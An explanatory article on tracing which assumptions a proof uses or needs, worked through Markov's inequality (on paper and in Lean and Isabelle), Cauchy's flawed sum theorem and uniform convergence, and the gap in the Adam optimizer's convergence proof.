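# Finding where a proof depends on an assumption: tracing, counterexamples and machine checking

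## What it means for a proof to use or need an assumption

A mathematical theorem is a statement that if certain assumptions hold, then a conclusion follows. Its proof is a chain of steps from the assumptions to the conclusion. Authors usually list the assumptions together at the top, and readers can't tell from the list alone which ones matter, at which step each is used, or whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

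This matters in practice when somebody wants to rely on the theorem. Suppose a paper proves that an idealized training algorithm converges, or that an idealized machine is safe. The theorem has six assumptions, and the real system violates two of them. The conclusion may well still hold for the real system if the author assumed those two only for convenience, but if it can fail without them, the theorem guarantees nothing about that system.

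*Proving Theorems (and other statements)* (Ruff, Shor and Goemans, 2024), a handout for an MIT mathematics class, tells students to identify how their proof uses each hypothesis, and then to ask whether the statement still holds with one of them removed. These two questions are easy to confuse, so it helps to define some terms.

An *assumption*, or hypothesis, is a condition under which a theorem asserts its conclusion. Some assumptions are silent, as in the formula 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n+1)/2, where the notation implies that n is a natural number. A proof *uses* an assumption if some step relies on it, and *proof tracing* means marking every such step. A theorem *needs* an assumption, given the others, if the conclusion itself can fail without it, not just this proof. Such an assumption is also called *load-bearing*. To show that an assumption is needed, one looks for a *counter-model*, an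 example that satisfies all the other assumptions but violates this one and makes the conclusion false. *Weakening* an assumption means replacing it with a less demanding one that follows from it.

Whether an assumption is used depends on the particular proof, but whether it is needed depends only on the statement being proved. The distinction came up among users of Lean, a program for checking proofs. In *a true proof assistant wow moment*, Kirov (2025) described an exercise that asked first for a proof and then for the hypotheses the result needs. Lean had flagged two hypotheses as unused, and another user asked whether the exercise was about hypotheses "not needed or not used". Kirov correctly replied that the two unused hypotheses are not needed, but that a better proof might avoid the two used ones. A counterexample with an empty set showed that one of those two is needed, and Kirov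 expected the same to follow for the other by symmetry.

### Assumptions about the world and assumptions for the mathematics

If the theorem is about a model of something real, it also matters why the author made an assumption. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, sort the assumptions of economic models into three kinds by purpose. A *substantive* assumption (their word is "substantial") is a real claim about the mechanism under study. A *tractability* assumption makes the mathematics manageable. It is typically false, but the author hopes this doesn't affect the result. A *Galilean* assumption sets a known outside influence to zero to isolate the mechanism, as when a physicist ignores friction.

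It is not a problem if a result disappears when somebody changes a substantive assumption, because that assumption describes the mechanism the model is about. But if the result disappears when somebody swaps one tractability assumption for another, it may be an artefact of the mathematics. Fuller's *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a match made in heaven?* traces this worry to the biologist Richard Levins, whose concern was that for many models it is unclear whether a result comes from the realistic assumptions or depends critically on an unrealistic one.

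Authors' own labels are only a rough guide to the role an assumption plays, because one assumption can serve two purposes. Models of perfect competition, for example, assume that buyers and sellers take prices as fixed, which is a claim about how people behave and also makes the calculus much easier. Kuorikoski and colleagues concede that, outside a few clear cases, it is hard to know in advance which assumptions are of which kind. They think that rederiving a result from different assumptions helps to sort them, and that it guards against error by showing that the result does not depend on a particular false assumption. They also report two objections. The philosopher James Woodward holds that such rederivation does not make the conclusion more credible, and Nancy Cartwright complains that modellers rarely perform it on the tractability assumptions, where it matters most. The tests below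 can show whether a conclusion depends on an assumption, but not whether the assumption is true of the world.

### Markov's inequality: trace, counter-model, weakening

Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity can be large when one knows only its average. Let X be a random quantity that is never negative, with finite average (expectation) E[X], and let a be a positive number. Then

P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X]/a.

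If the average wait at a clinic is 10 minutes, at most a quarter of the patients wait 40 minutes or longer.

In the proof, 1(X ≥ a) denotes the quantity that equals 1 when X ≥ a and 0 otherwise, and likewise for 1(X < a).

1. Split the average at the threshold: E[X] = E[X·1(X ≥ a)] + E[X·1(X < a)].
2. The part below the threshold is at least zero: E[X·1(X < a)] ≥ 0.
3. In the part above it, replacing X by a can only lower the average: E[X·1(X ≥ a)] ≥ a·P(X ≥ a).
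4. Therefore E[X] ≥ a·P(X ≥ a), and dividing by a gives the inequality.

The proof uses the non-negativity of X only in step 2. Step 3 doesn't need it, because that step holds for any X with a finite average. The condition a > 0 is needed only for the division in step 4. Similarly, in Mathlib's *Markov's inequality*, the documentation of this result in Lean's main mathematical library, the form without a division holds for every threshold, and only the divided form requires the threshold to be neither zero nor infinite.

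This proof uses non-negativity, and a counterexample shows that the theorem needs it. Let X be +1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each, and let a = 1. Then P(X ≥ a) is 1/2 and E[X]/a is 0, so the inequality P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X]/a fails. The average is finite and a is positive, so the example violates only non-negativity. Therefore, no proof of the theorem can drop non-negativity without adding another assumption in its place.

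Running the counter-model through the proof line by line shows which step fails. Step 1 becomes 0 = 1/2 + (−1/2) and step 3 becomes 1/2 ≥ 1/2, which are both true. Step 2 becomes −1/2 ≥ 0, which is false. Any correct proof of the theorem must have a step that fails in the counter-model. If the reader had not marked that step as using the assumption, the reader's trace is wrong.

The trace also shows how the assumption can be weakened. Step 2 requires only that E[X·1(X < a)] ≥ 0, so that condition can replace non-negativity, and the rest of the proof stands. The new condition is weaker because it allows X to be negative sometimes. For example, suppose a = 2 and X is −1 with probability 1/4, +1 with probability 1/4 and 4 with probability 1/2. The values below a contribute zero to the expectation, so the condition holds, and the inequality correctly gives 1/2 ≤ 1.

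The new condition is less of an improvement than it looks, though, because it covers only a single threshold a. Proving the bound this way for every positive a requires the condition for every positive a. Letting a shrink towards zero then gives E[X·1(X ≤ 0)] ≥ 0, so X must be non-negative with probability 1, which is practically the original assumption.

Nor is the weakened condition the mildest one possible at a fixed threshold. Let X be −1 or 3 with probability 1/2 each and a = 1. The part below the threshold averages −1/2, so the condition fails, yet the inequality reads 1/2 ≤ 1 and is true. (An assumption that a theorem needs is one without which the conclusion *can* fail. It does not have to fail every time.) What rescues the inequality is the excess of X over a in the upper part, which step 3 threw away. Keep that excess, and the condition becomes

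E[X·1(X < a)] + E[(X − a)·1(X ≥ a)] ≥ 0,

which is the conclusion rearranged. Weakening, if one pushes it far enough, always ends up at the conclusion itself. A sensible place to stop is the mildest condition that somebody could check without already knowing the answer.

### What a proof assistant adds

A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, is software that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. In *formalization*, a person translates the definitions, the statement and the proof into the program's language. They write steps of roughly the size a person would use on paper, and the program's automation expands these into elementary steps. A small separate part of the program, the *kernel*, then checks the expanded proof.

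*What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's internals, explains that the automation is kept separate from the kernel for the sake of trust. The automation can be large, convenient and buggy because the kernel still checks every proof it produces. The kernel is only relatively small. Van Doorn (2025) guessed at about 20,000 lines of code for Lean's kernel and 6,000 to 8,000 for independent checkers. Where a proof may be deliberately misleading, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends checking it with several independently written kernels.

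When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in play, but it may not be the statement the author meant. Even a *vacuous theorem*, which is true only because nothing satisfies its assumptions, will pass. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including through other theorems, so it exposes any unfinished proofs among them. This is a form of automatic tracing, but it covers only the axioms of the logic and the library. For a theorem's own hypotheses, the simplest experiment is to delete one and run the check again.

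Markov's inequality, for example, has three assumptions in Isabelle's *Theory Bochner_Integration*: the function has a finite integral, it is non-negative except perhaps on a set of measure zero, and the threshold is positive. The proof uses both the ordinary integral and one for non-negative functions, which counts any negative value as zero. One line replaces the second integral with the ordinary one, and the rule that permits this requires non-negativity. If the theorem doesn't assume non-negativity, the proof can't meet that requirement, and Isabelle rejects the line. In the ±1 example, the ordinary integral is 0 and the other is 1/2, so the line is actually false without the assumption.

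The error caused by deleting a hypothesis depends on how the proof refers to it. If a Lean proof mentions the hypothesis by name, deleting it produces the error "Unknown identifier" wherever the name occurs. The Lean Language Reference's *About* page describes this error for names no longer in scope. The Isabelle proof cites its assumptions under one collective name, so deleting an assumption leaves no name undefined, and the proof fails at a step that the automation cannot finish.

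Either way, the failed check shows only that this proof uses the assumption. The check also fails at a different step from the one found by tracing the proof on paper. Isabelle's line requires the average of X, with negative values counted as zero, to equal the plain average, which happens only if X is non-negative with probability 1. Someone who traced only the Isabelle proof would find nothing to weaken. The paper proof instead splits the average at the threshold, and the weaker condition follows from step 2.

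Formalization can also hide an assumption or create a need for one. Mathlib's page on Markov's inequality gives divided and undivided forms in which the function's type restricts its values to between zero and infinity. Non-negativity is therefore not a listed hypothesis, and a reader who deletes the hypotheses one at a time will never test it. (The library also has a version for real-valued functions, which does list non-negativity.) Isabelle's library creates a need for an assumption, because it assigns the integral 0 to any function without a finite integral. On paper, a non-negative X with infinite average satisfies Markov's inequality trivially, because the right side is infinite. But if P(X ≥ t) = 1/t for every t ≥ 1, the average is infinite, and the formal version of P(X ≥ 2) ≤ E(X)/2 would read 1/2 ≤ 0. Isabelle's theorem has to assume a finite average only because of this convention.

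Once a formal proof exists, rechecking it after a change takes little work. In the discussion that Kirov started, the mathematician Terence Tao recalled a three-week project to formalize a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture with the constant 12. After somebody improved the informal proof to give 11, the team changed the number in one line and fixed the errors that Lean then reported, which took about a day.

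### What the tests can settle

If a correct proof does not use an assumption, the theorem does not need it, because the same steps prove the statement without it. This inference can fail if the proof has a gap, because closing the gap may require the assumption that appeared unused.

A proof can use an assumption that the theorem does not need. For example, n(n+1) is even for every positive integer n. A proof by induction that starts at n = 1 and works upward depends on n being positive. Another proof uses the fact that one of any two consecutive integers is even, so it also works for zero and the negative integers.

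A counter-model is an example that satisfies all the assumptions except the one in question and makes the conclusion false. If one exists, no proof can reach the conclusion from the other assumptions alone. This follows from *soundness*, which means that anything derived from a set of statements by the rules of logic is true in every example that satisfies those statements.

Whether a theorem needs an assumption depends on which other assumptions are kept. Suppose an author states Markov's inequality with an extra assumption, E[X] ≥ a. The ±1 example no longer shows that non-negativity is needed, because its average is 0 and a is 1, which violates the extra assumption. No other example can show it either, because if E[X] ≥ a, the right side of the inequality is at least 1, and a probability never exceeds 1. Non-negativity can therefore be dropped if the extra assumption is kept. The extra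 assumption can also be dropped if non-negativity is kept, because the ordinary proof doesn't use it. Neither assumption follows from the other, but if both are dropped, the ±1 example refutes the theorem. A reader who tests a list of assumptions one at a time therefore has to start again with the shortened list after every deletion.

Sometimes every known proof uses an assumption, but nobody has found a counter-model that shows it is needed. A result from logic gives limited help in this case. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that first-order logic is *complete*, which means that if a statement is true in every structure that satisfies the axioms, then it has a proof from the axioms. (In a first-order theory, "for all" and "there exists" range over the objects of the theory, not over arbitrary collections of them.) So when we delete an assumption, either the conclusion has a proof from the remaining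 assumptions and the background axioms, or some structure satisfies them all and makes the conclusion false. Such a structure must violate the deleted assumption, since otherwise the original theorem would apply to it.

Completeness guarantees that a statement has either a proof or a counter-model, but it gives no general method for telling which. A computer can list all proofs one after another and will eventually reach a proof of the statement if one exists. If none exists, the search may run forever. Checking only finite structures does not solve this, because an unprovable statement may have only infinite counter-models. A counter-model may also be of little use. For a statement about whole numbers, it may satisfy the axioms of arithmetic yet contain extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones, with the statement failing only there. In second-order logic, where "for all" may range over every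 collection of objects, the completeness guarantee fails under the standard interpretation.

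## Cauchy's theorem on sums of continuous functions

The statement of Markov's inequality lists every assumption, so a reader only has to find where the proof uses each one. A proof can also rest on an assumption that nobody has written down. A famous example is a theorem in the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy's 1821 textbook, *Cours d'analyse*. A counterexample appeared in print five years later, but nobody traced the fault to a particular step for another two decades.

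The theorem is about an infinite series of functions, u₀(x) + u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … . A function is continuous if its value changes by as little as we like when x changes by a small enough amount, so its graph has no jumps. The series converges at x if the sum of its first n terms, s_n(x), approaches a limit s(x) as n grows. Cauchy claimed that if every term is continuous near some value of x and the series converges there, then the sum s is also continuous there.

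In his proof, Cauchy split the sum s into s_n + r_n, where s_n is the sum of the first n terms and r_n is the remainder. If x increases by an infinitely small amount, s_n also changes by an infinitely small amount, because it is a sum of finitely many continuous terms. He wrote that the change in r_n becomes insensible along with r_n itself if n is very large. He concluded that s can change only by an infinitely small amount.

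Cauchy's text has no inequalities at this point. In modern form, the argument is the estimate

|s(x+h) − s(x)| ≤ |s_n(x+h) − s_n(x)| + |r_n(x+h)| + |r_n(x)|.

To prove continuity at x, one has to push the left side below any given tolerance ε for all small enough h. It is enough to get each term on the right below ε/3:

1. The series converges at x, so some large n makes |r_n(x)| < ε/3.
2. With that n fixed, s_n is continuous, so |s_n(x+h) − s_n(x)| < ε/3 for all small enough h.
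3. The series also converges at x+h, so |r_n(x+h)| < ε/3 if n is large enough.

The problem is in step 3, because step 1 has already fixed n. Raising n to suit the point x+h changes the function s_n, so h may have to shrink again to satisfy step 2. The new point x+h may then require a still larger n. The stated assumptions don't guarantee that this process ends.

### From the exception to the guilty step

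In 1826 the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel wrote that the theorem "admits exceptions", in the English version that Today in Science History gives. His example was the series

sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − … .

Every term is continuous and the series converges for every x. Between −π and π its sum is x/2, which rises towards π/2 as x approaches π. At x = π every term is zero, so the sum is 0, and just beyond π the sum is close to −π/2.

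An exception like this shows that some step of the proof fails, but not which one. Seidel found the step in *Note über eine Eigenschaft der Reihen, welche discontinuirliche Functionen darstellen* (1847), which doesn't mention Abel. He started from Dirichlet's proof that Fourier series, which are sums of sines and cosines, converge even when they represent functions with jumps. Seidel reasoned that Cauchy's theorem therefore couldn't hold in general, so its proof must contain a hidden assumption that fails for every series of continuous functions whose sum has a jump.

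He wrote down the three inequalities that the proof needs to hold at once. Then he fixed a tolerance and, for each distance h from x, defined ν(h) as the number of terms one must take before all later remainders at x+h stay below that tolerance. Because the series converges, ν(h) is finite for each h. If ν(h) stays below some fixed N for all small h, one can use that N for all of them, and the proof works. If ν(h) grows without limit as h shrinks, no single N works for all nearby points, and the proof fails.

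Seidel anticipated the objection that if ν(h) grows like 1/h, it must be infinite at h = 0, so the series would diverge at x itself, contrary to assumption. He answered that nobody had shown ν to vary continuously. It can grow without limit on both sides of x and still be finite at x. His own theorem, which reverses Cauchy's, is that a convergent series of continuous functions converges arbitrarily slowly near a jump in its sum.

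The modern name for the missing condition is *uniform convergence*. It differs from ordinary, or pointwise, convergence only in the order of the quantifiers "for every" and "there is":

- **Pointwise:** for every ε > 0 and every x, there is an N such that |r_n(x)| < ε for all n ≥ N.
- **Uniform:** for every ε > 0, there is an N such that, for every x, |r_n(x)| < ε for all n ≥ N.

In the pointwise version N may depend on x. In the uniform version it may not. The phrase "for n large enough" fits both, and so it is a good place for an assumption to hide. When tracing a proof, it helps to stop at each such phrase and write down what has already been fixed and what n is allowed to depend on. (The order of quantifiers matters again in the convergence results for the Adam optimizer, a training algorithm.)

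### The failure in numbers

A simpler example than Abel's is the series whose partial sums are s_n(x) = xⁿ on the interval from 0 to 1. Its terms, x, x² − x, x³ − x² and so on, are all continuous. The sum is 0 for every x below 1 and 1 at x = 1, so it is discontinuous at x = 1.

At n = 100 and x = 0.99, the partial sum is about 0.37, although its limit there is 0. The remainder falls below 0.01 after 44 terms at x = 0.9, 459 at x = 0.99 and 4,603 at x = 0.999. At x = 1 the remainder is exactly zero from the first term on. Seidel described this behaviour, in which ν grows without limit as x approaches the jump but has an ordinary value at the jump itself.

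With x = 1 and h = −0.0001, the left side of the three-part estimate is 1, the size of the jump, and the remainder at x = 1 is 0. For n = 100, the partial sum changes by only about 0.01, but the remainder at 0.9999 has size 0.99. Raising n to 50,000 reduces that remainder to about 0.007, but the partial sum then changes by 0.993. The two terms add up to exactly 1 for every n, so a larger n reduces the remainder only by increasing the change in the partial sum by the same amount.

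On the interval from 0 to 0.9, xⁿ is never more than 0.9ⁿ, so the same 44 terms are enough at every point, and Cauchy's proof is correct as it stands.

### How much of the condition the theorem needs

Cauchy's theorem needs an extra assumption, because xⁿ is a counter-model without one. But uniform convergence asks for more than is necessary. Seidel left it open whether a series could converge arbitrarily slowly near a point without having a jump there. It can. Take the partial sums

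s_n(x) = n·x·e^(−nx)

on the interval from 0 to 1. At x = 0 they are all 0, and at any fixed x > 0 the exponential factor eventually wins, so the limit is 0 everywhere. That limit is continuous. The derivative is n·e^(−nx)·(1 − nx), so the maximum is at x = 1/n, where the value is 1/e, about 0.37. As n grows, the hump moves left and gets narrower, but it never gets lower. No n brings the remainder below 0.3 on the whole interval, so the convergence isn't uniform.

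The trace shows that Seidel's requirement could be weakened, because the proof at x needs only *some* n for which the remainder is below the tolerance at x and at all points close enough to x. With Seidel's ν, every later remainder must also be small at those points. For n·x·e^(−nx) at x = 0, even n = 1 meets the weaker requirement, because the remainder at h is then smaller than h. Seidel's requirement fails, because the hump reaches distance h when n is about 1/h.

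As with Markov's inequality, the weaker condition is equivalent to the conclusion, here the continuity of s at x, given the other assumptions. If s is continuous at x, then so is r_n = s − s_n, so an n that makes the remainder small at x also makes it small nearby. Uniform convergence is more useful in practice because one can often check it without knowing the sum.

There is also more than one way to fill the gap, so the flawed step doesn't by itself determine the missing assumption. According to *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022), the logician Abraham Robinson found that the 1821 theorem becomes correct if one adds either uniform convergence or *equicontinuity* of the partial sums. Uniform convergence repairs the proof by making the choice of n independent of the nearby point. Equicontinuity means that a single bound on h keeps the change in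 s_n small for every n, so one can choose h first and then take n large enough for both x and x+h.

### Lakatos on building the lemma into the theorem

The philosopher Imre Lakatos made this episode a case study in his book *Proofs and Refutations*. The appendix *Another case-study in the method of proofs and refutations* (2015) describes a pattern he calls proof analysis. Somebody proposes a conjecture and a rough proof, which breaks the conjecture into smaller claims, or lemmas. Then someone finds a counterexample to the conjecture. Mathematicians go back through the proof to find the "guilty lemma" that the counterexample violates, which nobody may have stated before. They state it explicitly and make it a condition of the theorem.

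The hidden lemma here is that a single n works for all the points near x. Abel's series violates this lemma, and the improved theorem is that a *uniformly* convergent series of continuous functions has a continuous sum.

Lakatos contrasted this with *exception barring*, or retreating to a class of cases with no known exceptions. Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, explains that on Lakatos's account Abel did this by restricting theorems of analysis to functions that have a power series. The restriction avoids the exceptions but also excludes many functions for which the theorem holds. For example, the series with terms sin(kx)/k² is not a power series, but its remainder after n terms is at most the sum of 1/k² over all later k. That bound is the same for every x, so the series meets Seidel's condition and its sum is continuous.

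Currie describes the aim as separating exactly the functions for which the theorem holds from those for which it fails. Uniform convergence doesn't achieve this, because the functions n·x·e^(−nx) converge to a continuous limit without converging uniformly. But it improves on Abel's restriction by identifying the property that makes the argument work.

Lakatos also lists a later stage, in which mathematicians check the accepted consequences of the refuted conjecture. Cauchy had used his theorem to derive the binomial series

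(1+x)^μ = 1 + μx + μ(μ−1)/2 · x² + …

for x between −1 and 1. He needed the sum to depend continuously on the exponent μ, and he cited the faulty theorem for this. The result survives. If μ stays between −M and M, the size of the term in xⁿ is at most M(M+1)…(M+n−1)/n! times |x|ⁿ. These bounds don't involve μ, and they have a finite total because the ratio of each to the one before approaches |x|, which is less than 1. One N therefore serves all exponents in the range, and the repaired theorem applies.

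### Did Cauchy's own assumption exclude the exceptions?

So far "convergent for every x" has meant convergent at every real number. Some historians think Cauchy meant more than that.

Cauchy returned to the theorem in 1853, after what *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021) describes as decades of silence on the subject. He now required that the sum of the terms from u_n up to, but not including, u_n′ "always" (*toujours*) become infinitely small for infinitely large n and n′ > n. He tested this assumption on sin x + ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x + …, which is Abel's series shifted so that a jump falls at x = 0. For large n, the remainder after n terms at x = 1/n is close to the integral of (sin t)/t from 1 to infinity, which is about 0.62, so the series violates the 1853 assumption. Historians dispute how the word "always" excludes this series, and whether the 1821 theorem already meant the same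 thing.

Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues (2017), in *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms*, quote historians on both sides. Judith Grabiner holds that Cauchy failed to distinguish pointwise from uniform convergence in his work on series of functions. Enrico Giusti takes the word "always" in Cauchy's 1853 version to mean that one n works for every x, and Ivor Grattan-Guinness wrote that uniform convergence "was tucked away in the word 'always'". On this reading, the 1821 theorem is false and the 1853 version corrects it.

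The other reading, which Bascelli and colleagues defend, takes Cauchy's infinitely small quantities literally. On this reading, x ranges over more than the real numbers, and "always" includes points such as x = 1/n with n infinite. Robinson, who gave infinitesimals a rigorous foundation in the 1960s, proved that a sequence converges uniformly exactly when the remainder is infinitesimal at all points of the enlarged domain for every infinite n. This condition has no "for every … there is" whose order could be confused. For the partial sums xⁿ, it fails at x = 1 − 1/n, where xⁿ is infinitely close to 1/e. The value 0.37 at n = 100 and x = 0.99 is a finite example of the same behavior.

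Detlef Laugwitz argued that Cauchy's supposed errors are correct theorems when read with Cauchy's own concepts. According to nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem*, Lakatos also came to argue that the theorem was true as Cauchy intended it. Craig Fraser objected that Laugwitz's reading reflects a theory Laugwitz had helped develop in the 1950s. Bascelli and colleagues reply that Laugwitz was describing how Cauchy argued and did not credit him with a modern number system.

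Cauchy's 1853 text strongly supports the infinitesimal reading. He evaluates the remainder at x = 1/n, and if he already required convergence at every real x, it is hard to see what "always" could add except further points. The evidence for 1821 is weaker. The theorem lacks the word "always", and Robinson himself thought that version needed an extra assumption. Bascelli and colleagues leave open whether Cauchy changed his assumption in 1853 or only clarified it.

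## The convergence proof of the Adam optimizer

Cauchy's 1821 theorem lacked a condition that mathematicians had no name for yet. The convergence theorem for Adam, the algorithm that trains most large neural networks, is a modern example. It has a long and careful list of assumptions but lacks one that its proof relies on.

Training a network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures its errors. Gradient descent does this by repeatedly subtracting a multiple of the *gradient*, the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced, also gives each parameter its own step length. For a single parameter x with gradient g_t at step t, it computes

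m_t = β1·m_{t−1} + (1 − β1)·g_t

v_t = β2·v_{t−1} + (1 − β2)·g_t²

x_{t+1} = x_t − α_t·m_t/√v_t.

Here m_t is a running average of recent gradients and v_t is a running average of their squares. Older gradients fade by a factor of β1 or β2 at every step, and the usual values are 0.9 and 0.999. The step size α_t shrinks over time in the theory. Because of the division by √v_t, a parameter whose gradients are always tiny moves about as far as one whose gradients are always large. (In practice Adam also corrects m and v for starting at zero, and adds a small constant ε to the denominator. Neither removes the problem below.)

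Kingma and Ba analysed Adam as a method for *online convex optimization*. At each step the algorithm picks a point x_t, then receives a loss function f_t and incurs the loss f_t(x_t). The functions can come in any order, but each must be convex, meaning its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. The *regret* R(T) after T steps is the total loss minus the total loss of the best single point x*, chosen in hindsight. If R(T)/T tends to zero, the algorithm does as well on average as that point.

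Adam's convergence theorem assumes that the gradients never exceed some size G, that the points Adam visits stay within some distance D of each other, that β1² is less than √β2, that the step size is α_t = α/√t, and that β1 decays geometrically. It concludes that the regret R(T) grows no faster than √T, so the average regret tends to zero.

### Following the proof to the telescoping sum

When β1 = 0, m_t equals g_t, and the proof becomes short enough to trace in full. Here d_t denotes (x_t − x*)² and w_t denotes √v_t/α_t.

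1. Because f_t is convex, f_t(x_t) − f_t(x*) ≤ g_t·(x_t − x*).
2. Subtract x* from both sides of the update and square: d_{t+1} = d_t − 2g_t·(x_t − x*)/w_t + g_t²/w_t².
3. Solve for the middle term: g_t·(x_t − x*) = ½w_t·(d_t − d_{t+1}) + g_t²/(2w_t).
4. Sum over all steps. The terms g_t²/(2w_t) add up to at most a constant times √T, because v_t is at least (1 − β2)·g_t² and the gradients are no larger than G.
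5. Regroup the other terms by d_t. Apart from the factor ½, they come to at most w_1·d_1 + (w_2 − w_1)·d_2 + … + (w_T − w_{T−1})·d_T.
6. Replace every d_t by its upper limit D². The sum then telescopes: all the w's cancel except the last, which leaves D²·w_T. This is at most D²·G·√T/α.

The error is in step 6, which replaces d_t with something larger. This gives an upper bound only if the number multiplying d_t isn't negative. Reddi, Kale and Kumar pointed out in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019) that the proof therefore assumes that √v_t/α_t never decreases. This doesn't follow from any of the assumptions Kingma and Ba list.

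The same step of the proof is valid for two older methods. Plain gradient descent has v_t = 1, so w_t = √t/α, which always grows. In AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam, v_t is the unweighted average of all squared gradients so far. Multiplying it by t gives their sum, so w_t = √(g_1² + … + g_t²)/α, which can't shrink because each new term is a square.

Adam's average of squared gradients, v_t, can decrease. If the current gradient is zero, v_t falls to β2 times its previous value, while t grows only by the factor t/(t − 1). With β2 = 0.999, w_t therefore decreases at every step with a zero gradient once t passes 1,000.

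Reddi and colleagues also found faults in two supporting lemmas. One bounds the sum of |g_t|/√t by 2G times the square root of g_1² + … + g_T². This is false for g_t = 1/√t with G = 1, since at T = 31 the sum is about 4.03 and the bound is about 4.01. The induction step in the lemma's proof works if every non-zero gradient has size at least 1, which is another unlisted assumption. This gap has little effect on the conclusion, because |g_t| ≤ G already bounds the sum by 2G√T, which is enough for a regret of order √T. Tracing a proof can reveal several unlisted assumptions, only some of which matter for the conclusion.

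### Three slopes that send Adam the wrong way

A theorem can be true even if its proof contains an invalid step, so Reddi and colleagues also built a counterexample. The parameter x must stay between −1 and 1, and if an update takes it outside this interval, the algorithm moves it to the nearer endpoint. The loss functions are straight lines whose slopes repeat the cycle C, −1, −1, with C greater than 2. The three losses in each cycle add up to a line with slope C − 2, which is positive, so the best constant choice of x is −1. The counterexample uses β1 = 0 and β2 = 1/(1 + C²).

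Setting C = 3 makes β2 = 0.1. The gradients don't depend on x, so v_t soon settles into a cycle of three values. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) gives formulas for these values. The moves below are in multiples of the step size.

| Gradient | Settled v_t | Adam's move | Gradient descent's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | −1.05 | −3 |
| −1 | 1.72 | +0.76 | +1 |
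| −1 | 1.07 | +0.97 | +1 |
| Whole cycle | | +0.68 | −1 |

Only the large gradient points the right way, but it also increases v_t in the same step, so Adam divides it by nearly 3. By the next step, most of its contribution to v_t has decayed, and the two small gradients act at almost full strength. Adam therefore drifts to +1, the worst point in the interval. The loss there is 2 higher per cycle than at x = −1, so the average regret does not shrink to zero but stays at 2/3 per step.

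If we run the counter-model through the proof, as we did with Markov's inequality, only step 6 fails. Once Adam has reached +1, every cycle starts with d_t = D² = 4. The large gradient moves x back by about 1.05·α_t, so d_t drops by about 4.2·α_t. At the next step, w_t drops by about 1.55/α_t. The product of the two drops is about 6.5, however small α_t has become, and the second small gradient adds another 0.3. The sum in step 5 therefore exceeds the bound in step 6 by about 6.8 per cycle. This error grows in proportion to T, while the whole bound was supposed to grow like √T.

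The example differs from the original theorem only in pushing x back into an interval, which Kingma and Ba's algorithm doesn't do. Without this, x would drift off to infinity and violate their assumption that the points stay within a distance D. Moving a point to the nearest point of an interval never takes it further from an x* inside the interval, so the move never raises d_{t+1} and the proof needs no changes. If the proof's six steps were valid, they would also prove the theorem for this version, where it is false.

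### The general theorems and AMSGrad

One bad choice of β2 proves little about Adam as people use it, since nobody trains with β2 = 0.1. Reddi and colleagues therefore proved two broader results. Their order of choice matters:

- For every fixed β1 and β2 with β1 < √β2, there is an online convex problem on which Adam's average regret does not tend to zero.
- For every such β1 and β2, there is also a problem with randomly drawn losses on which Adam does not converge to the optimum.

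The usual settings satisfy β1 < √β2. In the first result, the slope is C once every C steps and −1 otherwise, and C has to be large enough for the given β1 and β2. One of the proof's three conditions is that β2^((C−2)/2)·C² is at most 1. For β2 = 0.999, this requires C to be about 42,600, so each slope of that size is followed by about 42,600 slopes of −1. The proof requires this condition, but smaller values of C may also work. In the random version, the slope is C with a small probability and −1 otherwise, which shows that the failure doesn't depend on a fixed cycle.

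"On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond" also reports an experiment on a milder example, where the slope was 1,010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise. With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.99, Adam went to +1, although the optimum was −1.

Reddi and colleagues' repair, AMSGrad, replaces v_t in the denominator with the largest v so far. This maximum can't decrease and α_t can't increase, so the missing condition always holds. In the example with C = 3, the maximum stays at about 8.21. The three moves become −1.05, +0.35 and +0.35, and x drifts towards −1. They proved that AMSGrad's regret grows no faster than √T if the domain and the gradients are bounded and the momentum coefficient β1 is less than √β2 and decays suitably over time.

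That proof also had a gap. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that it treated unequal hyperparameters as equal, as did the original Adam proof. In Kingma and Ba's proof, the mistake comes just before the telescoping sum. With momentum, each difference d_t − d_{t+1} is multiplied by 1/(1 − β1,t), where β1,t is the momentum coefficient at step t. The proof replaces this factor with the larger 1/(1 − β1), although the difference may be negative. Step 6 contains the same kind of mistake. This one disappears when β1 = 0, so the short trace above could not have revealed it. Simplifying a proof before tracing it saves work but can remove the step where an assumption enters.

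Tran and Le gave a new convergence proof for AMSGrad and proposed a modified algorithm, AdamX. Reddi and colleagues revised their own paper in 2019 to track the changing coefficient and add a term for it.

### Fixing the problem first

People continued to use unmodified Adam successfully, with settings that the counterexamples cover. In *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) traced the discrepancy to the order in which the problem and the settings are chosen. Reddi and colleagues choose β1 and β2 first and then construct a problem on which Adam fails to converge, whereas in practice people start with a problem and tune β1 and β2 to it.

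In their setting the loss f is the sum of n functions, one for each batch of training data, and need not be convex. They assume the following:

- The gradient of each batch's loss changes at a limited rate: moving the parameters by some distance changes it by at most L times that distance.
- The total loss f has a lower bound.
- At every point, the squared lengths of the n batch gradients add up to at most D1 times the squared length of the full gradient, plus D0.

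Each choice of n, L, D0 and D1 defines a class of problems. They proved that every such class has a threshold below 1 such that Adam with β2 above the threshold and β1 < √β2 gets close to a *critical point*, where the gradient of f is zero, on every problem in the class. More precisely, the smallest expected gradient length up to time T falls like log T/√T, down to a floor that depends on D0 and is zero when D0 = 0. In that case, every batch gradient is zero wherever the full gradient is, which is plausible for a network large enough to fit all its training data.

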